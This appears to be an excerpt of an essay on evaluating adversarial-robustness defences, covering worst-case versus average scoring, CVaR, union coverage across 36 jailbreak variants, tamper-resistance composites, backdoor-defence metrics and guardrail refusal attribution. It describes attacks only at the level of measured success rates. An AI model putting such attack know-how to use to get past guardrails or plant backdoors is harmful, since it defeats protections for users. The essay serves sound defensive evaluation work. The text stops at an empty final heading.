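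The square in the formula is a convention, and a cube would be just as easy to justify. No known group of attackers divides its efforts in the ratio 1 to 1/4 to 1/9. Weighted accuracy is a reasonable way to keep a leaderboard from depending entirely on one attack, but it doesn't estimate how often a real attacker will succeed.

### A few dangerous attackers among hundreds

CVaR suits tests with hundreds of attackers, where the single worst result may seem too narrow a basis for a decision. Andam and colleagues argue for it in their study of reinforcement-learning agents. They ran 432 versions of one learned attack, PA-AD, against each of five agents and sorted the agents' rewards. They judged one agent the most robust because it never suffered a catastrophic loss. A different agent ranked first by both mean and median, although it failed catastrophically against some attackers.

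Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of the 432 attackers reduce one agent's reward to zero and the others leave it at 5,000. Its mean reward is about 4,769 and its median is 5,000. A second agent that earns 4,500 against every attacker looks worse by both measures, although no attacker can do it serious harm. With α = 5%, the first agent's CVaR is below 500 and the second's is 4,500.

A tester can't save work by finding the strongest attackers once and reusing them on every defence. Andam and colleagues trained six defences and listed the strongest 5% of attacker configurations against each, which is about 22 out of 432. They then compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, the number of configurations on both lists divided by the number on at least one, and found that the similarities were low. Two lists of 22 with four configurations in common, for example, have a similarity of 4/40,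 or 0.1.

Measuring the worst case takes a lot of computing time because the search must be repeated for each defence. Testing six methods on one simulated robot took about 8,292 hours of processor time, not counting the tuning of the defences. Andam and colleagues also tried choosing the attackers' settings at random, with up to 56 configurations. The results approached those of the full search as the number of configurations grew, but no random search found a stronger attack than the full search did. A tester with little computing time can use random search to show that a defence is weak, but needs a much wider search to argue that it's strong.

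The choice of α can decide which defence ranks first. On the Walker2d robot, the existing method SA-Reg scored 6,129 without an attack and 401 under the worst attack, while the study's own method, Advis, scored 4,627 and 2,155. Advis scored higher when Andam and colleagues averaged over the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, and SA-Reg scored higher when they averaged over more. With 2,328 attackers, 2% is about 47, so the choice between the two defences depends on whether the robot's owner expects an attacker to find one of those 47. On the other two robots in the main test, Advis led at every level from 1% to 10%.

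An additional test with a different training algorithm shows a less certain reversal. On the Hopper robot, SA-Reg scored higher than a third method, Radial, under the worst attack (992 to 955) and over the worst 1% (995 to 980), but lower over the worst 5% (999 to 1,016). These differences are smaller than most of the reported standard deviations.

Andam and colleagues recommend a small α where rare failures are unacceptable, and a larger one where performance against a broad range of attacks also matters. The tester should choose α before seeing the scores, because otherwise they could pick the level at which their own defence wins. Publishing the whole curve, as Andam and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

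CVaR doesn't fully protect against padding. Suppose five attackers out of 100 reduce an agent's reward to zero and the rest leave it at 5,000. The average over the worst 5% is zero. If the tester adds 100 useless attackers, the worst 5% contains ten attackers and the average rises to 2,500, although the five dangerous ones are as effective as before and the minimum is still zero. A CVaR figure is therefore informative only if the reader knows how the tester chose the attackers.

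### Thirty-six variants of one attack

For language models, the gap between the worst single attack and the per-input worst case can be very large. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran 36 variants of one attack against three open-weight models, using the same 100 harmful requests each time. The variants combined six values of one parameter with six of another.

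They call the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds union coverage. If *S*(*v*) is the set of requests on which variant *v* succeeds and *P* is the set of all requests, then

union coverage = |*S*(1) ∪ *S*(2) ∪ … ∪ *S*(36)| / |*P*|

This is 100% minus the per-input worst case, with requests as the inputs and refusals as the correct answers. The table gives attack success rates, so higher numbers are worse for the defender. The medians are calculated from the published results for each variant.

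| Model | Median variant | Mean variant | Best variant | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2% | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0% | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

On Mistral-7B, the median suggests that the attack hardly ever works, but an attacker who tried all 36 variants would succeed on every request. The other combinations fall in between, with an average of 52% over the strongest quarter of the variants and 73% under GRB's weights. On Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.1-8B, 24 of the 36 variants never succeeded, so the medians are zero.

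The mean and median depend heavily on which parameter values the tester decides to include. On Mistral-7B, four of the six values of one parameter account for almost all the failures. Without them, the mean would rise from 15.9% to 40%, but the best variant would still score 81%. This also affects the second measure that Maple and colleagues propose, the Variant Sensitivity Measure:

VSM = (best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate

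For Mistral-7B, VSM is (81 − 15.94)/81, or 0.80, and without those four values it would be 0.51. VSM is a useful warning that one published success rate may not be typical of the attack, but it's less useful for comparing two attacks unless the testers searched equally sensible parameter ranges for both.

Maple and colleagues found the same gap between the best version and the union for a different attack. The attack's three versions, each run for the maximum number of rounds, succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests against Mistral-7B. At least one of the three succeeded on 88%. If the versions succeeded independently of one another, that figure would be 1 − 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31, or about 93%. The versions therefore tend to succeed on the same requests, but they differ enough to make trying all three worthwhile.

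As with the 392 responses per goal, some of the union coverage may come from having more attempts. To show that the variety matters, a tester would have to compare the union with 36 repetitions of the best variant. The distinction may not be important to a defender, since the attacker succeeds either way.

A union also accumulates the mistakes of the program that judges the answers. If the judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and its mistakes are independent, then a request that gets 36 harmless answers has a 30% chance of being counted as a successful attack. People should therefore check a sample of the requests that only one or two variants appeared to break.

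Maple and colleagues agree that testers should report the best success rate, but not that it measures everything an attacker can do. It assumes the attacker uses the same variant on every request, and someone who can switch between variants will do better. On Mistral-7B, a company that fixed only the requests vulnerable to the best variant would leave 19 of the 100 requests open to other variants.

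### Rankings that change with the worst attack

A set of defences can also rank differently when each is scored by its result against the worst attack instead of its average across attacks. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, compare seven defences meant to keep open-weight language models refusing harmful requests after an attacker has tampered with the models. They apply five attacks to each defence on eight models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters.

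A model that answers everything with gibberish produces little harm, so they don't rank defences by harm alone. Their composite score multiplies three quantities, each between 0 and 1:

composite = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, share of test accuracy retained)

Coherence is the share of answers that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that address the question. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Test accuracy comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The last factor compares the defended model with the original. Brugere and colleagues calculate the composite once with the average harm over the five attacks, which they call breadth, and once with the harm under the worst attack, which they call exposure. The last column gives the relative fall from breadth to exposure.

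| Defence | Composite, average harm | Composite, worst harm | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.741 | 7% |
| RR | 0.563 | 0.323 | 43% |
| ART | 0.556 | 0.403 | 28% |
| LAT | 0.517 | 0.215 | 58% |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.225 | 53% |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.230 | 41% |
| AMRA | 0.378 | 0.326 | 14% |
| None | 0.469 | 0.170 | 64% |

INSEP, the study's own defence, ranks first whichever way the attacks are combined. LAT drops from fourth of the seven defences to last, and RR from second to fourth, while AMRA climbs from last to third. LAT falls so far because its protection varies widely between attacks. Its harm score, averaged over the models, is 0.003 under one attack and 0.506 under another. A plain mean gives equal weight to the attacks that LAT stops almost completely and those that defeat it.

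A defence can have a small fall and still be poor. AMRA often damages the model it protects, so its composite was already low and falls by only 14%. On one model, just 17% of the answers given under AMRA addressed the question. AMRA's harm scores are fairly low under all five attacks, so the worst attack isn't much worse than the average.

These results required more than one attack, because with only one the ranking of the defences would have depended partly on which attack was chosen. The attack that was strongest against all eight undefended models was one of the weaker ones against INSEP, and a different attack did the most harm to INSEP on four of the eight.

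Even the worst-attack composite may be too favourable. Brugere and colleagues find the attack that does most harm on average over the requests, but an attacker could keep several tampered copies of a model and put each request to all of them. Taking the worst case for each request would cover this, and no defence could score better that way. They also didn't test attackers who optimise their method against the defended model. When they let three of the attacks search more widely on the smallest Llama model, INSEP's worst harm score was 0.328. In the main test it can't have been above 0.22, because the composite there was 0.780 and its other two factors are at most 1.

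### Objections to using the worst case

The worst case is less pessimistic than some researchers think, because robust accuracy still averages over inputs that the attacker didn't choose. A respectable average can coexist with very fragile inputs, as *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* shows. The paper gave 1% of the training pictures a wrong label, choosing pictures that a similar model found hard to tell apart from another class. It trained the network with standard adversarial training, then searched for small changes that would make the network return to the correct label. Within a limit of 8/255, the search succeeded on 91.10% of the pictures whose wrong label the network had learned, while the ordinary attack success rate on the same network was 36.82%. These pictures are artificial, so 91.10% doesn't estimate the risk for normal ones.

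The objection is stronger when nobody is searching for the worst change. A camera on a factory line has to cope with dust and poor lighting, which don't adapt to the model. Probabilistic robustness is designed for this. It is the chance that the model stays correct when the change is drawn at random from a stated distribution. If the distribution is unknown, *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) offers a more cautious version that allows for a whole family of distributions. The paper proves that

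worst-case robustness ≤ the cautious version ≤ probabilistic robustness

for any distribution in the family. The cautious version can be strictly higher than the worst case if harmful changes exist but are so rare that a random change has no chance of hitting one. A determined attacker can still find them, so neither probabilistic measure should replace the worst case when there is one.

Another complaint, which has some truth in it, is that a minimum depends on one noisy result. If ten attacks are equally strong and each score has an independent standard error of 1.6 points, which is typical for 1,000 pictures and a robust accuracy near 50%, the lowest score will be about 2.4 points too low on average. The bias is smaller when all the attacks use the same pictures, because their errors are then similar. The tester can remove the bias by choosing the strongest attack on one half of the pictures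 and measuring its success on the other half.

If an attack finds a harmful change to a picture through a lucky random starting point, and the tester confirms that the change is within the limit and fools the model, then the model is vulnerable on that picture, even if rerunning the attack doesn't find the change again. With reinforcement-learning agents and language models, however, a bad score can be due to chance, so the tester should repeat the worst attack several times before relying on its score.

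Comparing the minimum with CVaR at a low level is a quick way to check whether the minimum is an isolated result. In Andam and colleagues' additional test, which paired three methods with three robots, the average over the worst 1% of attackers was never more than about 5% above the minimum. In all nine cases, then, other attackers did nearly as much damage as the worst one.

Adding attacks can never raise a defence's worst-case accuracy, but measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, so a lower figure from a valid attack is more accurate. When Scionis and colleagues limited the sum of all the changes to a picture, their group of attacks did at least as well as AutoAttack on 8 of 13 models with 4,000 queries, and on all 13 with 12,000. The program that chose the groups gave some attacks only 100 or 200 queries, because those attacks quickly found changes that the others missed and gained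 little from running longer.

If a defence tested against 20 attacks is compared with one tested against two, the more thoroughly tested defence will probably have the lower score, and its developers will be penalised for their care. Both defences should face the same range of attacks. When someone finds a stronger attack, the tester has to run it on all the defences. Using a mean wouldn't avoid this work, because adding an attack can also raise or lower the mean.

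### Defences tested under several perturbation norms

A norm measures the size of a change to a picture. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any colour value, ℓ2 is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and ℓ1 is the sum of the changes to all the values, ignoring their signs. A limit on each norm creates a separate threat model, so the average score measures how well a defence holds up against an attacker who picks a threat model at random. If a real attacker may use any of the three, the tester should count a picture as safe only when every attack under every norm fails.

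This is the per-input worst case again, with the norms added to the list of attacks. *S2O* (2026), which tests a training method on CIFAR-10, calls it union accuracy and notes that it can't exceed the lowest accuracy for any single norm. The experiments use two sets of limits:

| Set | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 2/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Larger | 8/255 | 1.5 | 12 |

In the smaller set, every change that the ℓ∞ limit permits is also within the ℓ2 limit. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by 2/255 gives a Euclidean length of (2/255) · √3,072, or about 0.43, which is below the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. With perfect attacks, the union accuracy would therefore be the same without the ℓ∞ test, but a plain mean would still give that test a third of the weight. In the larger set, a change within the ℓ∞ limit can have a length of up to about 1.74, which is above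 the ℓ2 limit of 1.5, so each limit permits some changes that the other forbids.

Defences trained for one norm often do badly under another. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a paper about a testing framework, reports that every CIFAR-10 model tested was least robust under ℓ1, and that the leading models scored 23.5 points lower under ℓ1 than under ℓ∞. This gap depends on the perturbation limits as well as the models, since a smaller ℓ1 limit would raise the ℓ1 scores. The limits should therefore be based on what an attacker could plausibly do, rather than chosen to make the three tests equally hard.

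Widening the threat model too far can make the worst case useless for comparing defences. Talluri describes an earlier benchmark, MultiRobustBench, that tested 16 models under nine types of attack at 20 strengths. Under the worst attack, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their averages had improved. The tester should leave out the most extreme changes in such a test if no real attacker could use them, but if one could, none of the models is safe to rely on, however high its average.

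A separate result for each norm is useful alongside any union accuracy. In the comparison by Scionis and colleagues, one model trained to resist several norms at once ranks near the top for ℓ1 and for limits on how many values change, but 15th for ℓ∞. A company whose threat model includes only small changes to each colour value (ℓ∞) would choose a different defence.

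## Combining datasets and model architectures

Taking the worst attack in each setting gives every defence one robust accuracy per setting. Attackers choose the attack but usually not the setting, so averaging these accuracies can be reasonable, as long as the tester states how much weight each setting gets.

A company can weight settings by how much it uses them. A survey isn't written for one particular company, so it usually weights the settings equally, which is only a convention. *Anytime Solver Evaluation with a Normalized Signed Primal Integral* (2026), a paper on comparing optimisation programs, gives each group of test problems equal weight. It warns that other weights may suit other purposes, and that readers need to know the weighting rule before they interpret any ranking.

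Some attackers influence the setting. Someone who uploads a sabotaged model for others to download chooses its architecture, and a criminal who can attack any of a hundred companies will look for the one with the weakest model. For attackers like these, the tester should take the worst case over the settings the attacker can reach.

### Results that change with the dataset

The weights can matter because defences work better on some datasets and architectures than on others, as research on backdoors shows. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model, often by tampering with its training data. For example, the attacker might add a small mark to some of the training pictures and label them all "deer". The trained model then works normally on unmarked pictures but labels marked ones "deer". The attack success rate is the share of marked pictures to which the model gives the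 attacker's label.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, tested 16 defences against 12 such attacks, using four datasets, four architectures and five levels of poisoning. One of their scores is the defence effectiveness rate:

DER = [max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

If a defence cuts attack success from 95% to 5% and lowers clean accuracy by two percentage points, its DER is (0.90 − 0.02 + 1)/2, or 0.94. A defence that changes nothing gets 0.5.

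In Wu and colleagues' results for one architecture with 5% of the training data poisoned, most defences had a much lower DER on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the traffic signs of GTSRB. This drop would lower the mean over the four datasets by a quarter of its size but would hardly change the median.

DER isn't fully comparable between datasets. Suppose a defence damages a model so badly that it gives every picture the same harmless label, and attack success falls from 95% to zero. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy falls from about 94% to 10%, for a DER of 0.56. On Tiny ImageNet, it falls from about 58% to 0.5%, for a DER of 0.69, because the model had less accuracy to lose. DER also depends on how well the attack worked before the defence was applied. If the attack succeeded only 60% of the time, even a perfect defence can't score above 0.80.

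*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, November 2025) found similar shifts on a wider range of datasets. It reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes. It then tested 15 or 16 defences (the paper gives both numbers) against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using four architectures. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

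No defence did well on all three datasets, and for NAD and Metasift, an average over CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K would not reflect performance on either dataset. NAD gave the best overall results on CIFAR-100, where it kept clean accuracy between the mid-60s and mid-70s on convolutional networks and held attack success to about 25%, but it severely damaged the models on ImageNet-1K. Metasift left CIFAR-100 models with only about 12% clean accuracy. On ImageNet-1K, it was the only defence that worked, with attack success of at most 1% and clean accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%.

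How well a defence worked also depended on the model architecture. On CIFAR-100, a defence called TR cut attack success to about 7% on a DenseNet-121, but only to about 51% on the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

### A defence that always fails is consistent

Abad and colleagues measure how much a defence's results vary between datasets with the Mean Absolute Difference Score, or MADS. For each experiment *e*, meaning one combination of attack, architecture and poisoning level, they calculate the mean attack success rate *μₑ* over the datasets, then average the distances from it:

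MADS = average over experiments *e* and datasets *i* of | ASR*ₑᵢ* − *μₑ* |

If a defence leaves attack success rates of 10%, 20% and 60% on three datasets in a single experiment, the mean is 30%. The rates are 20, 10 and 30 points from the mean, so MADS, the average of these distances, is 20. If the rate is 95% on all three datasets, MADS is zero, the best possible score, even though the defence stops almost no attacks.

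MADS also doesn't measure the damage a defence does to the model. Only TR, I-BAU and PDB scored near zero in the review. TR and I-BAU reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K to zero or nearly zero, and a model that misclassifies clean inputs can still have a low attack success rate on every dataset. PDB failed on ImageNet-1K, so its low score presumably comes from the easier datasets.

Attacks also vary in strength. Two of the attacks in the review, AdvDoor and Narcissus, had low success rates on MNIST even without a defence. A defence that did nothing would therefore get a high MADS, which would wrongly suggest that its effect was inconsistent. Testers can avoid this by calculating MADS from the reduction in attack success instead of the success rate. They should also report the average reduction, because a defence that never reduces attack success would still score as perfectly consistent.

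### Comparing each model with its undefended counterpart

A reduction like this is a paired difference. The tester subtracts the undefended model's score from the defended model's score in each setting, then summarises the differences across settings. Whatever makes a dataset easy or hard for both models largely cancels out.

A defended model's clean accuracy has to be compared with that of an undefended model with the same dataset and architecture. In *BackdoorBench*, ordinary training on Tiny ImageNet gives 44.9% clean accuracy with VGG19-BN, 57.8% with PreAct-ResNet18 and 77.0% with ViT-B/16. A defended model with 55% has therefore lost about 22 points if it is a ViT-B/16, lost about three if it is a PreAct-ResNet18 and gained about ten if it is a VGG19-BN. For the same reason, *VanillaBench* (2026) pairs each adversarially trained model on the RobustBench leaderboard with a standard model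 of the same base architecture. Comparing it with the average standard model would mix the effects of training and architecture. Some of the robust models have modified architectures, so *VanillaBench* can only pair them with the closest standard one.

For robust accuracy under strong attacks, comparing each defended model with its undefended counterpart often changes little, because the undefended model usually scores about zero across datasets and architectures. The comparison matters more for backdoors, privacy attacks and language models, where attack success without a defence varies widely.

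Subtracting before or after summarising gives the same result for a mean but can give very different results for a median. Here are invented attack success rates in three settings.

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95% | 90% | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| Defended | 30% | 85% | 38% | 51% | 38% |
| Reduction, in points | 65 | 5 | 2 | 24 | 5 |

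The mean reduction is 24 points, which is also the difference between the two means. The median reduction is 5 points, but the difference between the two medians is 52. That 52-point difference is between the undefended model in setting 2 and the defended model in setting 3, so it doesn't describe the defence's effect in any setting. If a study reports only the median for undefended models and the median for defended ones, readers can't work out the typical improvement.

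### Weighing a model that was never poisoned

In backdoor research, the undefended model is usually the poisoned one, which may be the wrong baseline for measuring how much a defence harms clean accuracy. The fall in accuracy may not come from removing the backdoor, because the defence might have done the same damage to a healthy model. In the review's CIFAR-100 experiments, models treated with I-BAU averaged 38.2% clean accuracy when a fifth of the training data was poisoned and 39.6% when all of it was clean, so accuracy was low even when there was no backdoor to remove.

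Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) measure this effect directly in *TARE*. They train a twin of each poisoned model with the same recipe and random seed but without the poison, then apply the same defence to both. (*BackdoorBench*'s software does not accept a poisoning level of zero, so most of the twins' training sets contain about ten poisoned pictures, too few to implant the backdoor.) They call the twin's loss of accuracy the tare, after the weight of an empty container. The table shows their result for fine-tuning, a defence that trains the model a little more on clean pictures, against the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10. The figures are calculated from published averages over 11 seeds.

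| | Before the defence | After the defence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 91.65% | 90.64% | 1.01 points |
| Never-poisoned twin | 93.71% | 93.58% | 0.13 points |

Fine-tuning lowers the poisoned model's score by 0.88 points more than the twin's. The poisoned model also started 2.06 points lower, so it is 2.94 points behind after the defence. Xu and colleagues show that how much of either gap comes from removing the backdoor can't be determined from these data, so they report the tare beside the usual drop without subtracting it.

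For some defences, the tare is larger than the reported cost:

| Defence | Reported cost (points) | Tare (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |

Fine-pruning seems to improve the poisoned model slightly, yet it costs the healthy twin about a point. A company that applies a defence to every model it downloads, without knowing which ones have backdoors, needs both columns. If a share *p* of the models have backdoors, the expected cost is

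(1 − *p*) · tare + *p* · reported cost

Benchmarks normally cover only the case *p* = 1, where every model has a backdoor and SAU loses fewer points than NAD. If one model in ten has a backdoor, SAU loses about 2.6 points on average and NAD about 0.5. By this formula, NAD loses fewer points whenever *p* is below about 77%.

Xu and colleagues also traced some apparent gains in accuracy to a configuration file. Training normally ends with smaller and smaller steps, which let the model settle. For three of *BackdoorBench*'s 16 attacks, the file schedules the first reduction in step size for the moment when training stops, so it never happens. The resulting models are undertrained, and a defence that trains them further makes them more accurate. On average, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD raised the accuracy of the never-poisoned twin for one of these attacks, WaNet, by 1.84 points, but lowered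 it by 0.78 points when the schedule was normal. Giving BadNets the faulty schedule turned a loss of 0.50 points into a gain of 2.08.

DER doesn't show these gains, because it counts any rise in clean accuracy as zero loss. Rankings of defences against a single attack are still reliable, since all the defences start from the same poisoned model, but averages over attacks are not. Of the 48 papers on backdoor defences that Xu and colleagues read in full, two base a claim of no accuracy loss on the undertrained models. One of these reported an average accuracy of 91.70% with its defence and 91.34% without it, but the average is higher without the defence when the two undertrained models are left out.

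### Refusals the model would have made anyway

Language models have a similar problem with guardrails, programs that screen requests before the model answers them. A harmful request can fail because the guardrail blocks it or because the model refuses it, and most studies report only the total. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counts the two separately. This takes no extra experiments, because the guardrail returns a fixed message whenever it blocks a request, and a blocked request never reaches the model.

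In one test with 100 requests, the guardrail blocked 28 and the model refused another 34, so the guardrail accounted for 45% of the refusals (28/62). Its share was between 41% and 45% in all four pairings of model and attack. It fell to 0% when the requests arrived in a form the guardrail couldn't read, and rose to 99% when the testers gave the guardrail the plain request behind each attack, which it would never see in real use. These conditions would look the same in a results table that listed only the guardrail, models and requests.

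The total can also make very different guardrails look alike. Two guardrails in front of the same model led to 100 and 91 refusals out of 100 requests. The first had blocked 99 of the requests itself, and the second had blocked none.

Even the guardrail's share doesn't show how much harm it prevents, because the model might have refused the blocked requests anyway. The tester has to run the same model without the guardrail to find out. In the test with 28 blocks, attack success was 57% without the guardrail and 48% with it, a drop of only nine percentage points, so most of the blocked requests would probably have failed without it.

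The benefit also depends heavily on the model. Without a guardrail, one model in the study had an attack success rate of 60%. A guardrail that could read the requests cut this to 2%, while two that couldn't left it at 59% and 61%. Another model's rate was only 6% without a guardrail, so no guardrail could have lowered it by more than six points. Zhang and colleagues used only a few models, but the same problem affects larger tables. An average reduction over many models can be small because the guardrail is poor or because attacks rarely succeeded on most of the models even without it. Readers can tell which only if the table includes the undefended rates.

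### Averaging within each dataset first

Researchers often test one dataset on more architectures than another, usually because it requires less compute. A plain average over cells gives that dataset more weight. For example, two defences might have the following robust accuracies, each under the worst attack.

| | Dataset 1, five architectures | Dataset 2, one architecture | Mean of all six cells | Mean of the two dataset means |
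|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence C | 58, 59, 60, 61, 62 | 20 | 53.3% | 40.0% |
| Defence D | 48, 49, 50, 51, 52 | 45 | 49.2% | 47.5% |

C leads if every cell counts equally, because dataset 1 then has five sixths of the weight, but D leads if the tester averages within each dataset before averaging over datasets. C also has the higher median across all six cells, 59.5% to 49.5%, and would still have it if C scored zero on dataset 2.

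Testers should average over training seeds first, then over architectures within each dataset, then over datasets. Without the first step, an architecture trained five times would count five times. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI-written code for graphics processors and other accelerators, likewise averages over the test cases for each task before averaging over tasks.

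Nesting gives the single cell for dataset 2 half of the weight in the result. If every cell has an independent error of the same typical size, this makes the nested mean about a third more uncertain than the plain mean. Testing a second architecture on dataset 2 would reduce that uncertainty far more than testing a sixth on dataset 1.

The tester must also decide what counts as a separate dataset or architecture. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain the same kind of small photographs, so if each gets as much weight as a collection of X-rays, small photographs are counted twice. ResNet-18 and ResNet-152 similarly belong to the same architecture family. Abad and colleagues therefore recommend choosing datasets of varying difficulty and architectures from different families, rather than just adding more datasets and architectures.

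The tester can also keep some results separate. *KernelGenBench* covers code from three sources and hardware from six platforms. Zang and colleagues compare the sources on a single platform, then the platforms on tasks from a single source, rather than combining everything into one ranking. A study of defences could likewise hold the architecture fixed while varying the dataset, and then do the reverse.

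### Cells that are missing

Few tables of results are complete. *BackdoorBench* contains 11,492 results, while a full grid of its attacks, defences, datasets, architectures and poisoning levels would have 15,360. The right way to handle missing results depends on why they are missing.

In the backdoor review, a missing cell means that the defence failed in that setting. Some runs on ImageNet-1K hit a time limit of 10 or 24 hours, and others needed over 300 gigabytes of memory. Leaving these cells out of an average favours defences that fail in the hardest settings. Suppose defence E has robust accuracies of 70% and 60% in two settings and can't run in a third, while defence F has 65%, 55% and 30%. Averaging the available cells gives E 65% and F 50%. But a company that chose E would have an undefended model in the third setting, with a robust accuracy of perhaps zero. Counting the missing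 score as zero lowers E's mean to 43.3%, below F's.

Zang and colleagues use a similar rule to compare hardware platforms. If a platform lacks the reference program needed to check a task, the task stays in the total and counts as a failure. The result then measures how well the whole system works on that platform, which is what a user cares about, but it doesn't measure how good the generated code is.

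If a result is missing because nobody ran the test, it is not evidence about the defence, and scoring it as zero would be unfair. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023) notes that such gaps are becoming more common as models and benchmarks grow. The tester can compare defences only on the settings in which all of them were tested. In the last example, E then scores 65% and F 60%.

*KernelGenBench* shows how much an average can depend on which tasks it includes. Two AI coding tools, Claude Code and OpenCode, used the same language model to write code for 50 tasks. Claude Code solved 26 and OpenCode 23. On the tasks each had solved, the new code ran on average 1.23 times as fast as the existing code for both tools. On the 18 tasks that both had solved, the average was 0.84 times for Claude Code and 1.12 times for OpenCode. The eight tasks that only Claude Code solved had raised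 its average.

If many defences are compared only on the settings they all share, few settings may remain, and those will often be the easy ones. Comparing each pair on its own shared settings keeps more of the data, but it can produce a cycle in which E beats F, F beats G and G beats E.

Some combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning level are impossible. Narcissus, one of the attacks in the backdoor review, poisons pictures of only one class, and each class in CIFAR-100 is only 1% of the data. Its average across poisoning levels on CIFAR-100 can't include the 5% and 20% levels used for the other attacks, so the tester should compare attacks only at levels they share.

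### Raw scores, normalised scores and ranks

Averaging raw scores works only if they use the same scale, as robust accuracies do. Other measures often use different scales, and *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* (2026) points out that the larger numbers then dominate the average.

Ranks can be averaged across tasks even when the tasks use incompatible measures. Halady, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?*, compared six vision models on 12 tasks that used several such measures, so they ranked the models within each task and averaged the ranks. They also ranked a simple baseline that copies the example answer, and one of the models ranked below it. A ranking of defences should likewise include the undefended model, to show whether any defence does worse than no defence.

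The weakness of ranks is that a lead of one point counts as much as a lead of forty. The invented robust accuracies below show this (rank 1 is best).

| Defence | Three datasets | Mean | Average rank, G and H only | Average rank, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 61, 55, 10 | 42.0% | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| H | 60, 54, 50 | 54.7% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| J | 5, 5, 30 | 13.3% | – | 2.67 |
| K | 4, 4, 20 | 9.3% | – | 3.67 |

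Defence G has a better average rank than defence H because it beats H by one point on each of two datasets, although it loses by 40 points on the third. Adding defences J and K to the comparison puts H ahead, even though G's and H's scores haven't changed and no one would choose J or K. The average win rate, which measures how often each defence beats another, has the same problem, because *fev-bench* (2025) proves that it always gives the same order as the average rank.

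*MARS* (2026) calls this problem "magnitude blindness" and multiplies each rank by a weight that grows with the distance from the best score:

weight = (best score − worst score) / (this score − worst score)

If three defences score 60%, 59% and 10%, the second defence has a weight of 50/49 and a weighted rank of 2.04. If it scores 35% instead, its weight is 2 and its weighted rank is 4. The worst defence needs a special rule because the formula would otherwise divide by zero.

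Another option is to standardise the scores within each dataset by subtracting the average over defences and dividing by the standard deviation. *ScoringBench* (2026) reports these standardised scores alongside ranks because they preserve information about the size of differences. With only two defences, though, that information is lost, because the better one always gets the same positive score and the other its negative, so G again beats H. As with ranks, the result also depends on which other defences are in the table. When the scores are all robust accuracies, raw values or paired differences are easier to interpret and avoid both problems.

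If defences really rank differently in different settings, no choice of scale can produce a ranking that holds in all of them. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026) examined methods for finding the cause of software failures, including six with results on the same 11 systems. In 10 of the 15 pairs, each method was more accurate than the other on at least one system. The other five pairs all involved the same method, which never beat another on any system. A table of defences with this pattern would support a claim about which defence is worst, but not about which is best.

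### When one score is zero

A geometric mean is the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores. It penalises uneven results more than an ordinary mean does. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated video, compares scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 with scores of 1, 0.75 and 0.05. Both sets have an ordinary mean of 0.6, but their geometric means are 0.600 and 0.335.

A single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero, and zeros are common in tests of robust accuracy. This limits a measure that otherwise seems suited to security, where a weakness in one place can matter more than strength elsewhere. A defence that scores 60%, 60% and 0% on three datasets would tie with one that scores 0% on all three. Rescaling each dataset so that the worst defence gets 0 and the best gets 1 worsens the problem, because every dataset then produces a zero. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026) uses this kind of rescaling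 and replaces the zeros with a floor of one billionth.

Setting a floor on the scores keeps the geometric mean from being zero, but the result then depends on the floor. The defence that scored 60%, 60% and 0% has a geometric mean of 15.3% with a floor of 1%, and 0.07% with a floor of one billionth.

Taking the geometric mean of attack success rates can favour the defence, because a single zero makes the whole mean zero. If an attack succeeds 0%, 90% and 90% of the time on three datasets, the geometric mean is zero, as if the attack never worked. The corresponding robust accuracies might be 100%, 10% and 10%, with a geometric mean of 21.5%. The arithmetic means are 60% for attack success and 40% for robust accuracy, which add up to 100%, as the two rates do on each dataset.

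Geometric means are better suited to ratios, such as a model's running time with a defence divided by its running time without it. If the defence doubles the running time in one setting and halves it in another, the ordinary mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which suggests that the defence slows models down. The geometric mean is 1, because the two changes cancel. The ordinary mean is still the right one for working out a total computing bill, provided that each ratio is weighted by the undefended running time in that setting.

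## Examining the results that stand out

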